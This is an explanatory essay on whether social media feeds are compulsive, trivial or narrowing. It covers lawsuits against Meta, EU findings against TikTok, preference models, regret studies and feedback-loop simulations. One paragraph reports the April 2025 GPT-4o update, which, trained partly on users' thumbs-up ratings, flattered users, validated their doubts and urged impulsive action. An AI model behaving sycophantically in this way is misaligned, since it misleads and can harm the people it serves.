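New Mexico's case against Meta was mainly about dangers other than addictive design. On 24 March, a jury ordered the company to pay $375 million for misleading consumers about its platforms' safety and failing to protect young users from predators, according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). A judge later found that Meta had created a public nuisance, roughly an unreasonable interference with public health or safety. The judge ordered Meta to put $567 million into a fund for teenagers' mental health and to adopt safety measures for young users, according to CNA's *US court rules Meta, other tech firms must face thousands of lawsuits* (2026).

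Tennessee went to trial against Meta in July, accusing the company of concealing harm to teenagers' mental health. Law360's *Instagram Wants Teen 'Sessions,' Not Time, Tenn. Jury Told* reports that Instagram's top data scientist testified that the company aims to increase the number of teenagers' sessions, not their total time on the app, though he admitted that their time had been rising too. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had told the Los Angeles jury that he was not trying to maximise the time people spend each month.

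If this is true, it is less reassuring than it sounds, because a company can increase sessions by getting people to check the app more often. Animal research suggests that checking may become a habit more easily than swiping. Hanna's hour of videos in bed would count as one session, but her glances at her likes during the day could count as six.

The designer who released infinite scroll in 2006 also testified, saying he had needed fewer than ten lines of code to add a delay that disrupted continuous scrolling (Law360's *Instagram Could Easily Disrupt User Permascrolling, Jury Told*). This suggests that a delay would be easy to build, but it is weaker evidence that one would help, because people may get used to interruptions. A Meta safety executive told the same jury that she could not "rule out" addiction to Instagram but had seen no evidence of anything beyond "problematic use" (Law360's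 *Meta Exec Can't 'Rule Out' Addiction But Doubts It, Jury Told*). The case ended in a settlement in August (Hall, 2026, *Internal Meta documents were at the center of Tennessee's historic social media*).

A larger trial, brought by 29 states, opened that month in a federal court in Oakland. Some projections put the possible damages at more than $1 trillion (Hutchinson, 2026, *Will Meta be found guilty of driving social media addiction?*). In the trial's second week, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle the claims of 47 states. It also agreed to a "hard cap" on children's daily time, pauses during use, limits on features such as like counts, and no push notifications during weekday school hours (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*).

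The settlement could change teenagers' use more than the Los Angeles verdict does, but it is poor evidence that the states were right. Its $17 billion cost is about 8.5% of Meta's 2025 revenue. A company that thought it had a 2% chance of losing $1 trillion would face an expected loss of $20 billion, so it might sensibly pay $17 billion even if confident of winning.

Hollingsworth LLP counts 10,000 pending claims by individuals and more than 800 by school districts. On 10 August, the federal appeals court for the western United States denied an attempt by Meta, Google, Snap and TikTok to use Section 230 to stop thousands of such lawsuits, according to CBS News' *Social media addiction lawsuits against Meta and TikTok can proceed, court rules*. The plaintiffs still have to prove their claims.

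### The feed as a mirror

California has also passed a law, SB 976, that bars platforms from giving minors a feed based on their past behaviour unless a parent consents, and limits a minor's default feed to one hour a day. Meta, TikTok and YouTube argued that choosing what to show a teenager is a form of speech protected by the First Amendment to the US Constitution.

On 5 August, the federal judge Edward Davila refused to block the main provisions while the case continues, because he thought this argument would probably fail. He wrote that a personalised feed is "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests". *A California judge just called your feed a mirror, not free speech* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports Davila's example of a platform that shows someone cat videos because software predicts they will watch, not because the company's directors think cats are good.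 Davila considers a decision to ban posts about self-harm different because it expresses a moral judgement.

Davila's metaphor suits the question he had to answer, whether the company is expressing a message, but it poorly describes how a feed works. A company can reorder Hanna's feed by changing the weights in its formula, even if her interests stay the same. The platforms could reply that newspaper editors are still editors when they print whatever sells.

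The metaphor creates problems for both sides outside this case. It is harder to explain why a feed is itself harmful if it only reflects a teenager's interests. But if ranking is the company's own speech, the company cannot so easily say that it just gives people what they ask for. Davila's word "perceived" also leaves open whether the software identifies users' interests correctly.

### The European Commission and TikTok

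The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess the risks their services create and to take reasonable and effective steps to reduce them (Isola, 2026, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*). A platform that assesses a risk badly can therefore break the law, even if regulators cannot prove that it harmed a particular person.

The European Commission issued three sets of preliminary findings against TikTok in 2026. The first, in February, concerned endless scrolling, autoplay and personalisation, and is close to the claim that use is compulsive. The second, in July, concerned the protection of minors. The third, published on 6 November, is close to the claims that feeds recycle users' past choices and are hard to get out of. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, the Commission objects that the more someone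 interacts with a type of content, the more of it TikTok recommends, which can be harmful if the content is about sadness, isolation or body image. This objection is about harmful videos, so it gives little support to the claim that feeds hold people to trivial ones.

Commission officials say the November findings were the first in which EU regulators directly challenged a major platform's use of engagement to choose what people see (Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*). The Commission accepts that TikTok identified some of the risks itself but says the company did not analyse them properly. It also considers TikTok's "not interested" button ineffective.

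Chan (2026), in *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*, reports that the Commission wants TikTok to give more weight to what users explicitly say they prefer and to stop relying on viewing time. This could change feeds a great deal. In the earlier example of the street fight and the darkroom lesson, the fight at first ranked higher only because Hanna was more likely to watch it to the end. If the software counted only likes, the lesson would score 0.10 and the fight 0.02.

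TikTok calls the November findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and says it gives users direct control over what they see. The findings are preliminary, and TikTok can respond before the Commission makes a final decision, which could bring a fine of up to 6% of the company's annual revenue.

### What the Los Angeles verdict is evidence of

Critics say the verdicts rest on bad science. In Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026), Mike Masnick argues that the lawyers relabelled editorial decisions as product defects, and that the lawsuits rely on a contested idea of addiction. He quotes the clinical psychologist Jacqueline Nesi, who thinks "addiction" may be the right word for a small number of people who cannot stop despite serious damage to their lives, but not for the vast majority of users.

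The usual reply is that negligence does not require a recognised disorder. *Jury Finds Meta and Google Negligent in Landmark Social Media Addiction Case* (2026), by the campaign group EPIC, compares platforms to a charger that starts a fire. Someone burned by a faulty charger does not need a diagnosis of addiction to claim negligence.

This is right about the law, but it answers only part of the criticism. When a fault causes a fire, it is obvious how the fault led to the injury. K.G.M. said the design harmed her by way of compulsive use, so the jurors had to believe that it made it harder for her to stop, or that it harmed her in some other way, such as by depriving her of sleep. They could believe this without calling her an addict, but they still had to decide what the design did to her, which is a scientific question.

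Nesi's view is also compatible with the verdict. Someone who spends 16 hours in a day on Instagram may well belong to the small group Nesi would call addicted. Nesi argues that reserving the word for this group strengthens the case against the platforms, because calling everyone an addict shifts attention from the platforms' design to individual diagnoses.

The verdict is therefore reasonable evidence that Instagram and YouTube contributed to one young woman's illness. Ten of the twelve jurors reached that conclusion after weeks of hearing both sides, though the appeals could still overturn it. The verdict is much weaker evidence about Hanna, or about teenagers in general, because people who sue over severe harm are not a random sample of users. The jurors also judged the "design or operation" of each service as a whole, so a company that wanted to make its app safer could not tell from their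 answers whether to remove autoplay, notifications or something else.

Lawsuits may contribute more to the science through the documents they make public than through their verdicts. Lawyers can force a company to hand over research it would never have published, and other scientists can then check the methods. If an appeals court overturned the verdict because of Section 230, its ruling would not settle whether Instagram harmed K.G.M. or change the value of Project Myst as evidence.

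## Whether what people click on is what they want, and when a pursuit is trivial

The European Commission wants TikTok to rely less on how long people watch and more on what they say they prefer. That would be a mistake if behaviour were a better guide to what people want. Economists distinguish revealed preferences, which are inferred from people's choices, from stated preferences, which people report. A feed that ranks posts by expected engagement relies on revealed preferences, because it treats watching a video to the end as a sign that the viewer wanted to see it.

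There is a good case for treating what people click on as what they want. Hanna may tell a survey that she wants documentaries because she would like to be someone who watches them, and she can say so without spending an hour watching one. As Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) point out in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, economists have usually given more weight to revealed preferences than to stated ones. What people say may not predict what they do, and they may say what they think a researcher hopes to hear. Data on behaviour is also plentiful, since every video produces some, while few people answer surveys. And a company that goes by behaviour doesn't have to decide what is good for Hanna.

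The argument depends on people mostly choosing what they want. If Hanna often keeps watching when she would rather stop, her viewing record will mislead even a company that wants only to please her.

### Two selves, one user

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a company that shows users more of what they click on to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after a guest empties it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may have been hoping that someone would take the bowl away.

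Their model divides each user into an impulsive self, which reacts to the video on the screen, and a reflective self, which thinks ahead. It has four quantities:

- Value (v̄) is what an average video is worth to the reflective self while she is still interested.
- The outside option (W) is what the same time would be worth to her away from the app.
- Span (q) is the chance, after each video, that the reflective self is still interested.
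- Moreishness (p) is the chance that a video makes the impulsive self go straight on to the next one.

A visit has two phases. While Hanna is interested, she gains v̄ − W from each video, and this lasts for 1/(1 − q) videos on average. Then she has had enough, but she can leave only when a video fails to grip her impulsive self. Until that happens, each extra video is worth nothing to her and costs her W. On average there are p/(1 − p) of these extra videos, so:

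videos watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

welfare = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Welfare here means the welfare of the user's reflective self, which also decides whether to open the app and stays away if it expects to end up worse off.

Suppose all videos are the same length, v̄ is 1.5 and W is 1. At first q is 0.9 and p is 0.5, so Hanna wants ten videos and watches eleven. The company then tries three changes to her feed.

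| Feed | Videos she wants | Extra videos | Videos watched | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 1 | 11 | 4 |
| More moreish (p = 0.8) | 10 | 4 | 14 | 1 |
| Interesting for longer (q = 0.923) | 13 | 1 | 14 | 5.5 |
| Extremely moreish (p = 0.9) | 10 | 9 | 0 (19 if she came) | 0 (−4 if she came) |

The more moreish feed and the feed that stays interesting for longer both raise her watch time by 27%, so a company that measures only the length of her visits cannot tell them apart. But the more moreish feed cuts her welfare by three-quarters, while the other makes her better off.

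If the company keeps making the feed more moreish, her watch time rises to 15 videos, at which point she gains nothing from the app. If the feed becomes more moreish still, she stops using the app. Kleinberg and colleagues think this could explain why people who announce that they are deleting their accounts are often among the heaviest users.

A video that is harder to stop watching may also be a better one. If the change that raised p to 0.8 also raised v̄ to 2, Hanna's welfare would be 6 instead of 4. Engagement can also be a poor measure of welfare when nobody loses control. Suppose p is zero and Hanna wants to learn to develop film. Five clear lessons worth 3 each would leave her 10 better off, while twelve padded ones worth 1.5 each would leave her only 6 better off. A company that maximises watch time would choose the padded lessons.

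The model's least realistic assumption is that Hanna foresees her own behaviour accurately. In the American experiment on time limits, people seemed to foresee only about three-quarters of the temptation they would feel. If Hanna believes p is 0.8 when it is really 0.9, she expects to gain 1 from each visit but loses 4, so she could keep visiting an app that makes her worse off, at least until she learns from experience. Another assumption, shared with the model behind that experiment, is that the more reflective choice is the right one.

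Companies could apply the model by asking people how long they had meant to stay and comparing this with how long they stayed, since the difference depends on moreishness. They could also ask whether longer visits leave people more satisfied. If satisfaction rises with the length of a visit and then falls, the videos are probably both valuable and moreish. Minimising unwanted viewing would be a poor goal, though, because a feed too dull for anyone to open would achieve it.

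### Whether people prefer what engagement ranking picks

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues studied 806 American Twitter users to test whether what people click on is what they want. They collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each person, and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. The users then rated whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one.

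Milli and colleagues report that people rated the tweets picked by Twitter's ranking algorithm slightly higher than those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations. But people rated the political tweets it picked 0.18 standard deviations lower than those in the chronological feed. The algorithm's picks also expressed much more anger, and they left readers angrier but also a little happier.

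Defenders of engagement ranking can say these results show that, on the whole, it gave people what they wanted. Critics can reply that the improvement was tiny, even though Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranking made people spend more time on the site. For politics, at least, the posts that held people's attention were not the ones they said they wanted.

Milli and colleagues also worked out what each person's feed would look like if it showed only the ten tweets they had rated highest out of about twenty. This feed was less angry and less partisan, but almost entirely because it left out tweets from the other side. It contained less hostility towards the reader's own side and about as much towards their opponents. People's stated preferences may therefore be a better guide to what they want without being any better for public debate. Each feed was drawn from only about twenty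 tweets, roughly half of them picked by the engagement ranking, so it is hard to say what a feed built this way from millions of tweets would look like.

In a more recent experiment, researchers designed a feed that gave less prominence to toxic posts and the most prolific posters. Northwestern University (2026) reports that people saw less toxic content and enjoyed the platform as much as before.

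### What people regret

Cho, Choi and colleagues, in *Reflect, not Regret*, followed 29 young adults in South Korea for a week and asked which parts of their social media use they regretted. They found three common patterns. People regretted checking posts from accounts they followed when there was nothing new to see. They regretted being sidetracked by recommendations the app placed next to a feature they had come to use, such as search. They also regretted watching "just a bit more" of a run of short recommended videos.

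In *What Social Media Use Do People Regret?*, Guo, Fu and colleagues (2024) took screenshots of 17 people's phones every five seconds during selected sessions and used an AI model to label what the participants were doing in social media apps. Each evening, the participants reviewed the screenshots and rated their regret. They regretted recommended posts and comment threads most, posts from accounts they followed somewhat less, and private messages and searches least.

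Their reason for opening an app mattered too. They regretted aimless use most, even more than use that began with the intention of browsing social media. One participant regretted Facebook less when it was "a nice break" than when it was a way to put off a task. When people opened a social media app to communicate, they ended up doing something else more than 60% of the time, though they regretted the visit only slightly more when they did.

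The most recent of these studies, *Before You Scroll Again* (Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues, 2026), collected 1,445 ratings from 21 people, mostly students, just after they had closed an app. Whether people thought they had stayed longer than intended predicted regret twice as well as the session's length did. When the researchers analyzed both together, the estimate for length fell by half, while the estimate for staying longer than intended barely changed. People also regretted sessions between midnight and 10 a.m. more than sessions at other times, even after accounting for length.

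This fits the two-selves model well, since the extra videos are the ones people regret. But participants reported their intentions only afterwards, on the same short survey as their regret, and someone who feels bad about a session may decide they never meant to stay so long. The average session also wasn't much of a problem. On scales from 1 to 7, regret averaged 3.46, and the comparison with what people had intended averaged 4.19, barely above the midpoint.

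The studies by Cho, Guo and their colleagues also can't show that recommendations cause regret. People may turn to recommended videos when they are tired or avoiding work, and might have regretted doing a crossword just as much. To find out, researchers would have to randomly vary whether people see recommendations, then ask the same questions.

### Ranking by what people say

Platforms have started to use viewers' survey answers to rank videos. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes one attempt. Meta asks randomly chosen viewers to rate how well a video matches their interests on a five-point scale, according to PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model* (2026). It uses the answers to predict how other viewers would respond. The company reports that people saw more niche videos and were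 more satisfied, and that engagement also rose. So what people click on and what they say they want need not conflict, although a company is more likely to adopt and publicise a change that increases both engagement and satisfaction.

Google has tried to separate enjoyment from passive viewing on YouTube Shorts, its short-video feed. *Mend the Measurement Gap* (Chang, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that first predicts how a viewer will respond from factors that reveal little about the video's appeal, such as its length and the viewer's usual behaviour. The method then treats the part of the response that this prediction doesn't explain as evidence of what the viewer thinks of the video. Its ranking score leaves out how likely a video is to provoke a reaction of any kind, because people also react to things they dislike. In a test on the live service, the method raised a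 measure of viewer enjoyment by 2.67%.

These methods probably find better videos, but they are less suited to showing whether someone has watched too many. Hanna could give each of sixty videos four points out of five and still wish she had stopped at twenty. Another video service asks viewers, "Are you satisfied with this video?" *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) defends this question on the grounds that it captures the immediate experience. In the two-selves model, the impulsive self has the most influence at that moment.

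Asking people about a whole visit would help. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports that some platforms ask users about their last session when they next open the app. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues) describes a survey Meta has developed about whether people intend to come back. In the model, the reflective self decides whether to come back, so that decision should be better evidence of welfare than watch time. In practice, people also open apps out of habit, and someone can intend to return to an app they wish they used less.

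Direct ratings can also mislead, as OpenAI found in April 2025. On 25 April it released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and three days later it began withdrawing the update. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It said its changes had weakened the main signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check" (quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*). A thumbs-up is more deliberate than a few more seconds of watching, but people still give it on the spot and may think worse of the answer the next day.

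### Three meanings of "trivial"

Whether Hanna wants to watch a video is a separate question from whether it is trivial. Critics of feeds rarely say what they mean by "trivial", which could have at least three meanings.

**Later judgement.** A pursuit is trivial if the person looks back and thinks that it wasn't worth the time.

**Endorsed desires.** In a 1971 paper, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished between wanting something and wanting that desire to guide what you do. A drug addict, for example, may crave the drug but hate the craving and not want to act on it. Frankfurt was writing about free will, but his distinction suggests a test for triviality. By that test, a pursuit is trivial for someone who does not want their desire for it to guide what they do.

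On an objective view of worth, a pursuit is trivial if it has little value, whatever the person thinks of it. John Stuart Mill held that some pleasures, such as those of the intellect, are higher than others. He proposed ranking pleasures by the preferences of people who know both kinds well.

Three invented people show how far these standards differ. A bus driver watches videos of clumsy dogs for an hour every evening. He plans this time, enjoys it, and is happy to be someone who relaxes this way. An accountant solves chess puzzles on her phone until three in the morning. She keeps trying to stop, and afterwards she thinks the time was wasted. A father reads serious reporting about a distant war all day and ignores his children. He thinks people ought to follow the news, but he knows the tenth article told him nothing new.

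| Standard | Dog videos | Chess puzzles | War reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later judgement | Not trivial | Trivial | Trivial, after the first few articles |
| Endorsed desires | Not trivial | Trivial | Partly: he wants to care about the war, but not more than about his children |
| Objective worth | Probably trivial | Probably not trivial | Not trivial, though each article adds less |

It seems odd to call the war reporting trivial. The problem for both the father and the accountant is that they cannot stop. If we judge triviality by regret or by unwanted desires, almost anyone who uses an app compulsively and minds doing so counts as doing something trivial. The triviality premise then adds very little to the compulsion premise.

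Considering objective worth does add something, but it also makes the full charge harder to prove, because a person would have to be unable to stop doing something that really is worth little. The bus driver's videos may be trivial, but he isn't trapped, while the accountant is trapped in a game that people have admired for centuries.

Mill's test is also hard to apply. Plenty of people know both novels and dog videos well, and choose the videos after a long day. Mill's answer was that people can lose their capacity for higher pleasures if they don't exercise it. He may have been right, but if we can dismiss anyone who prefers the videos as having lost that capacity, no one's preference can count in the videos' favour.

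### When the score becomes the aim

In *Value Capture*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2024) describes a problem that regret might not reveal. One of Nguyen's relatives went on a long-planned holiday in Europe with two friends who wore step counters. The friends refused to go to the opera because it involved too little walking, and cancelled dinners when they had not reached their daily target. Nguyen suspects they never consciously decided that steps mattered more than the opera.

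Nguyen uses the term "value capture" for what happens when someone with rich and subtle values enters a setting that offers a simplified version of them, usually a number, which comes to dominate their decisions. Nguyen's examples include likes and retweets on Twitter. Because a number is clear, it has an advantage over vaguer aims when people think about what to do and when they justify it to others.

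Hanna began photographing shopfronts because she wanted a record of streets that were disappearing. Suppose that a photo of a neon sign gets sixty likes, one of a boarded-up bakery gets three, and after a year she photographs mostly neon. If she has discovered that she loves neon, nothing has gone wrong. But there is a problem if she now judges what is worth photographing by how many likes it will get, and no longer by her own eye and her knowledge of the town. Nguyen compares this to buying values "off the rack" instead of tailoring them to one's own life.

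Value capture is a problem for both standards that rely on the user's own view. Hanna may not regret the neon photographs, and she may be glad that she wants likes. She would then later approve of the change because it has altered how she judges. The two-selves model would not account for this either, since its reflective self has fixed values.

People take values from others all the time, and they often benefit. A beginner who notices that her blurred photographs get no likes may learn to hold the camera still. Nguyen's argument is strongest when the number of likes leaves out most of what mattered to someone, and they have stopped checking it against anything else.

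The argument also doesn't show how often value capture happens on social media. The studies of posting found that likes only slightly affect how soon people post again, but value capture concerns what people post and why. Researchers could ask new users why they want to post, follow them for a year, and see whether those who got the most likes for one kind of picture had changed their aims as well as their pictures. The researchers would then have to show the users their original answers and ask them whether they had lost anything.

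### Objections to calling anything trivial

Many people will object that it is paternalistic for anyone else to decide whether dog videos are worth the bus driver's evening. This objection is strongest against judging pursuits by their objective worth, and much weaker against the other standards, which rely on the user's own view. A company that asked the accountant when she wanted to stop would hardly be imposing its values on her. A company also can't avoid the issue by relying on behaviour, because someone has to decide how much a like counts compared with a minute of watching, and that decision can change what Hanna sees first.

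How people act on the judgement that a pursuit is trivial also matters. Banning dog videos is a much bigger step than thinking an evening of them is a waste.

Another objection is that rest and play are valuable even though they produce nothing. This seems right, and it counts against any account of objective worth that values only study and high art. The bus driver may need his hour of dog videos more than an hour of reading Mill. But not every break is restful. The need for rest is a weak justification for a video that Hanna watches at one in the morning instead of sleeping, and people in the study by Ahmed and colleagues regretted late sessions more than other sessions. It would be better to ask people whether they feel rested than to assume they do because they were lying down.

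Past criticism of novels and television is another reason to be cautious about calling a pursuit trivial. In 1750 Samuel Johnson described novels as written chiefly for "the young, the ignorant, and the idle". In 1961 Newton Minow, who ran the American broadcasting regulator, called television "a vast wasteland". Universities now teach novels from Johnson's time and some television from Minow's.

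Critics of feeds can reply that a false alarm about novels does not make every later alarm false, and that feeds, unlike novels, change what they show next according to how long a person spent on earlier items. That difference matters a good deal for whether feeds are compulsive or narrow, but much less for whether a video is worth watching. Educated people have often been wrong about the worth of new forms of entertainment, which is a reason to distrust confident claims that short videos are worthless.

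### Which standard the evidence can test

Later judgement is the easiest standard to test, because researchers can ask people about it. But they need to ask both whether the person stayed too long and whether the activity was worth doing at all. The father reading about the war would answer yes to both.

Ahmed and colleagues asked people about meaning as well as regret. Sessions averaged only 3.15 out of 7 for meaningfulness, which is not surprising given that half of them lasted less than 90 seconds. But people regretted the less meaningful sessions only slightly more. The correlation was −0.18, so differences in meaning accounted for about 3% of the variation in regret. By their own account, these people spent much of their social media time on things that meant little to them, and mostly did not regret it.

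Evidence about which desires people endorse is less direct. People who set themselves a time limit show which of their desires they want to act on, so the estimate that self-control problems account for 31% of use is relevant here. But it covers how much people watch, not what they watch. Researchers are also developing feeds that follow people's values. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), 141 people compared Twitter's engagement ranking with a feed that favoured one of their own most important values, and said which feed reflected that value more. This tests whether people can see the difference. If they could switch between the two feeds for several months, their choices on calm mornings and at midnight would be better evidence of which desires they endorse.

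Surveys and experiments cannot settle whether one pursuit is objectively worth more than another, such as whether watching videos of clumsy dogs is worth less than playing chess. They can show what an hour of videos replaces, which matters because an hour of sleep is a greater loss than an hour of waiting for a bus. Anyone who thinks that the bus driver is wasting his evenings has to argue for that view, and the driver is entitled to disagree.

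## Whether feeds keep returning people to their past choices

Critics also say that feeds keep returning people to their past choices. The feedback loop between Hanna's clicks and her feed could help her if shopfronts disappear from it a day after she tires of them. The more serious charge is lock-in, where past choices shape the feed so strongly that it barely changes when the user's interests do.

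### Why a feed can be narrow

Suppose Hanna's feed is full of cooking clips. She may like cooking and not much else, the ranking rule may be leaving out other things she would enjoy, or months of cooking clips may have made her keener on cooking. More than one of these can be true, and a log of her viewing could look much the same in every case.

One way to tell these explanations apart is to add videos on other subjects to the viewer's feed. If she watches them, the ranking rule was leaving out something she wanted. If she skips them, she may always have preferred cooking, which critics don't object to, or her taste may have narrowed. Only a record of what she liked earlier could show which.

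### A feed with two topics

A ranking rule can produce a narrow feed even when a user's tastes are broad and never change. Suppose Hanna, who likes cooking and celebrity clips equally, opens a new account. The software counts her clicks on each topic, starting each count at one, and shows the topics in proportion to the counts. If the first clip is about cooking and she clicks it, the counts become 2 to 1, and the next clip has a two-thirds chance of being about cooking.

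Mathematicians call this process a Pólya urn. The shares swing widely at first and then settle, because after a hundred clicks, each new click moves them by less than a percentage point. Chance alone determines where they settle, and every split is equally likely, so one in five people with perfectly balanced tastes would end up with a feed that was at least 90% one topic.

Now suppose the counts stand at 80 for cooking and 20 for celebrities when Hanna loses all interest in cooking. If she clicks on every celebrity clip she sees, the feed becomes evenly split after showing her about 170 clips. If the counts were 800 and 200, it would take about 1,700. Under this rule, a long history takes longer to undo than a short one, unless the software gives old clicks less weight.

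If the software shows only the leading topic, Hanna's first click decides what she sees from then on. If she clicks on cooking, celebrity clips disappear. Their count stays at one even if she comes to hate cooking, because she cannot click on clips she never sees.

Choosing a tenth of the clips at random gives her a way back to celebrity clips. They make up half of the random clips, so they are 5% of the feed, or six clips a day if she sees 120. If cooking is 90 clicks ahead when she loses interest in it, celebrity clips take the lead after about 15 days. But if she still likes both topics equally, cooking gets clicks 19 times as fast and its lead keeps growing. To undo the original bad luck, the software would have to compare how often she clicks on each topic when she sees it, instead of comparing total clicks.

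Real ranking systems are closer to this, because they estimate the chance that a user will respond to each item. They can still go wrong if they never show items with low estimates. Suppose Hanna happens to skip the first two celebrity clips, so the software gives the topic a low estimate and stops showing it. As long as she keeps clicking on cooking, nothing will correct the mistake.

### When watching changes taste

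In the two-topic example, the clips Hanna sees do not affect what she likes. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, studied what happens if they do. In their simulations, a user's interest in an item is a number, μ, which is positive for things the user likes and negative for things they dislike. It determines the chance of a click:

P(click) = 1 / (1 + e^−μ)

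Each time the item appears, the user's interest in it, μ, rises by a small amount δ if they click and falls by δ if they don't. If μ is 1, Hanna clicks 73% of the time, so her interest rises by 0.46δ on average. If μ is −1, she clicks 27% of the time, so her interest falls by 0.46δ on average. Mild likes and dislikes therefore both tend to grow.

Jiang and colleagues call an interest degenerate if, given endless time, it strays without limit from where it began. Degeneracy is strong if the interest moves away for good, and weak if it keeps reaching new extremes but may come back in between. They prove that an interest in something the user sees repeatedly will degenerate under fairly mild conditions. The main condition for strong degeneracy is that strong likes and dislikes keep growing on average.

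The result depends heavily on whether clicking on something makes people more interested in it. If each click made Hanna slightly less interested in recipes, because she had seen enough for one day, her interest would tend to drift back towards the middle. Her interest would still be weakly degenerate, because over unlimited time chance would eventually carry it past any limit. Weak degeneracy is therefore little reason to expect anyone to get stuck within a lifetime of scrolling.

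The simulations compared five ways of choosing 5 items at a time from 100. All except random choice soon narrowed to the few items whose appeal grew fastest with clicks. The feed degenerated faster when the software had perfect information about the user's interests and always showed the favourites than when it had to learn those interests by trying things out. Degeneration was slowest with random choice, but it still happened. Adding a little randomness to the software with perfect information sped up degeneration, because the random picks included items whose appeal could grow faster. Adding more randomness slowed it down.

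The other remedy is a growing supply of items, which lets the software limit how often it shows each one. When new items arrived at a steady rate, interests stopped degenerating under the methods that explored, but not under the perfectly informed ones. The constant supply of new clips on video feeds may not be enough, because an item in the theory can be a whole category, and new topics arrive much more slowly than new videos. For example, Hanna might see a new recipe every time but never see another topic.

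### More varied people who are more alike

Recommendations might make each person's choices more varied while making different people's choices more alike. Suppose Hanna buys mostly film and her neighbour buys mostly fishing tackle. If recommendations lead both to buy coffee and vitamins as well, each buys a wider range of things, but their purchases have more in common.

*A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in simulated shopping based on the Amazon purchase records of 2,191 people. For two simulated years, each purchase came either from a list of 20 recommendations or from the person's own choice. The researchers varied the share of recommended purchases from none to all and regularly retrained the recommender on the results. They tested several recommenders, of which LightGCN and NeuMF differed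 most.

| Change when people go from ignoring recommendations to always following them | LightGCN | NeuMF |
|---|---|---|
| Unevenness of each person's purchases | 11% lower | 35% lower |
| Diversity of everyone's purchases combined | 28% lower | About the same |
| Overlap between different people's purchases | 110% higher | 33% lower |

So the effect depends heavily on the recommender. NeuMF, which was also the most accurate at predicting purchases, made people less alike. The effect also varied between buyers, and the lightest buyers' individual diversity hardly changed with either recommender.

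However, the measure of individual diversity is odd. It is the Gini coefficient, usually used to measure income inequality, and it covers only things the person has bought at least once. Someone who buys ten packs of coffee, ten of vitamins and nothing else scores 0, which is perfectly even. Someone who buys ten packs of coffee and one each of nine other things scores 0.43 and so counts as less diverse. When people relied completely on LightGCN, it recommended only the 20 most popular items, yet it still raised individual diversity by this measure. A feed that showed 20 topics in equal amounts would also count as very diverse.

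In a later study by the same group, *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) simulated music listening as well as shopping. After two years in the simulations, people who relied more on recommendations again generally had more varied consumption, slightly so for shopping and much more so for music. But within each simulation, individual diversity fell over the months at every level of reliance. People who relied heavily on recommendations started with more varied consumption and then narrowed much like everyone else.

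Barlacchi and colleagues go too far in concluding that the feedback loop gradually narrows what people consume. They also simulated people who ignored recommendations altogether. If diversity fell for them too, something other than the recommender must explain at least part of the decline. One cause could be the way diversity was measured. A person's first five purchases may be five different things, which gives a perfectly even score, but over two years the things they buy regularly will make up a larger share.

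Another likely cause is the way the simulated people choose, which is the same in both studies. When they ignore the recommendations, 40% of their options are things that are popular with everyone, 40% are things they have often chosen before, and 20% are new to them. The formula for picking among these options includes each option's popularity but not how much the person likes it. The simulated people never get bored, and they return to their past choices partly because the researchers built that in.

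These simulations are useful for comparing recommenders under the same assumptions, but they are weak evidence of how quickly Hanna's video feed narrows. She may need coffee every month, but she has little reason to watch the same clip again.

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, extend the worry about people becoming more alike to language models, which learn from what people write, influence what they believe and then learn from them again. They regard recommender systems as the closest analogy, but they expect whole populations to settle on the same beliefs because today's language models mostly learn from all their users together. Their evidence from real conversations is mixed, since the variety of ideas in people's messages fell after new GPT versions were released but in some cases rose over time.

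### What one extra video did to later feeds

The Chinese experiment with celebrity sleep reminders comes close to testing what happens when a feed includes something new. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 users whose late-night feeds boosted the reminders with 100,000 whose feeds did not. About 18% of the first group saw a reminder, compared with 2% of the second. The boost changed at most one of the roughly 400 videos in a day's feed. Yet the first group's total use stayed almost 1% higher for about six weeks after the campaign, and its late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week.

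Luo and colleagues' explanation is that the software had too little evidence of some users' interest in celebrities until the reminder supplied it. This is another example of the two-topic problem. But the feeds changed very little. Celebrity entertainment made up 2.03% of recommended videos in the comparison group. In the eight weeks after the campaign, it made up about 2.04% in the boosted group, a relative increase of 0.6%. Only about one in six of the boosted users saw a reminder because of the boost, so the change for them was probably about six times as large. Even then, celebrity videos would make up only 2.1% of their feeds.

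Games, astrology and anime all gained proportionally more than celebrity videos did, which the explanation doesn't easily account for. Luo and colleagues point out that the topics that gained most tended to be those already common in celebrity fans' feeds. That fits with the software having learned something about these users' wider tastes. But if it had learned from a celebrity video that they liked celebrities, we might expect celebrity videos to gain the most.

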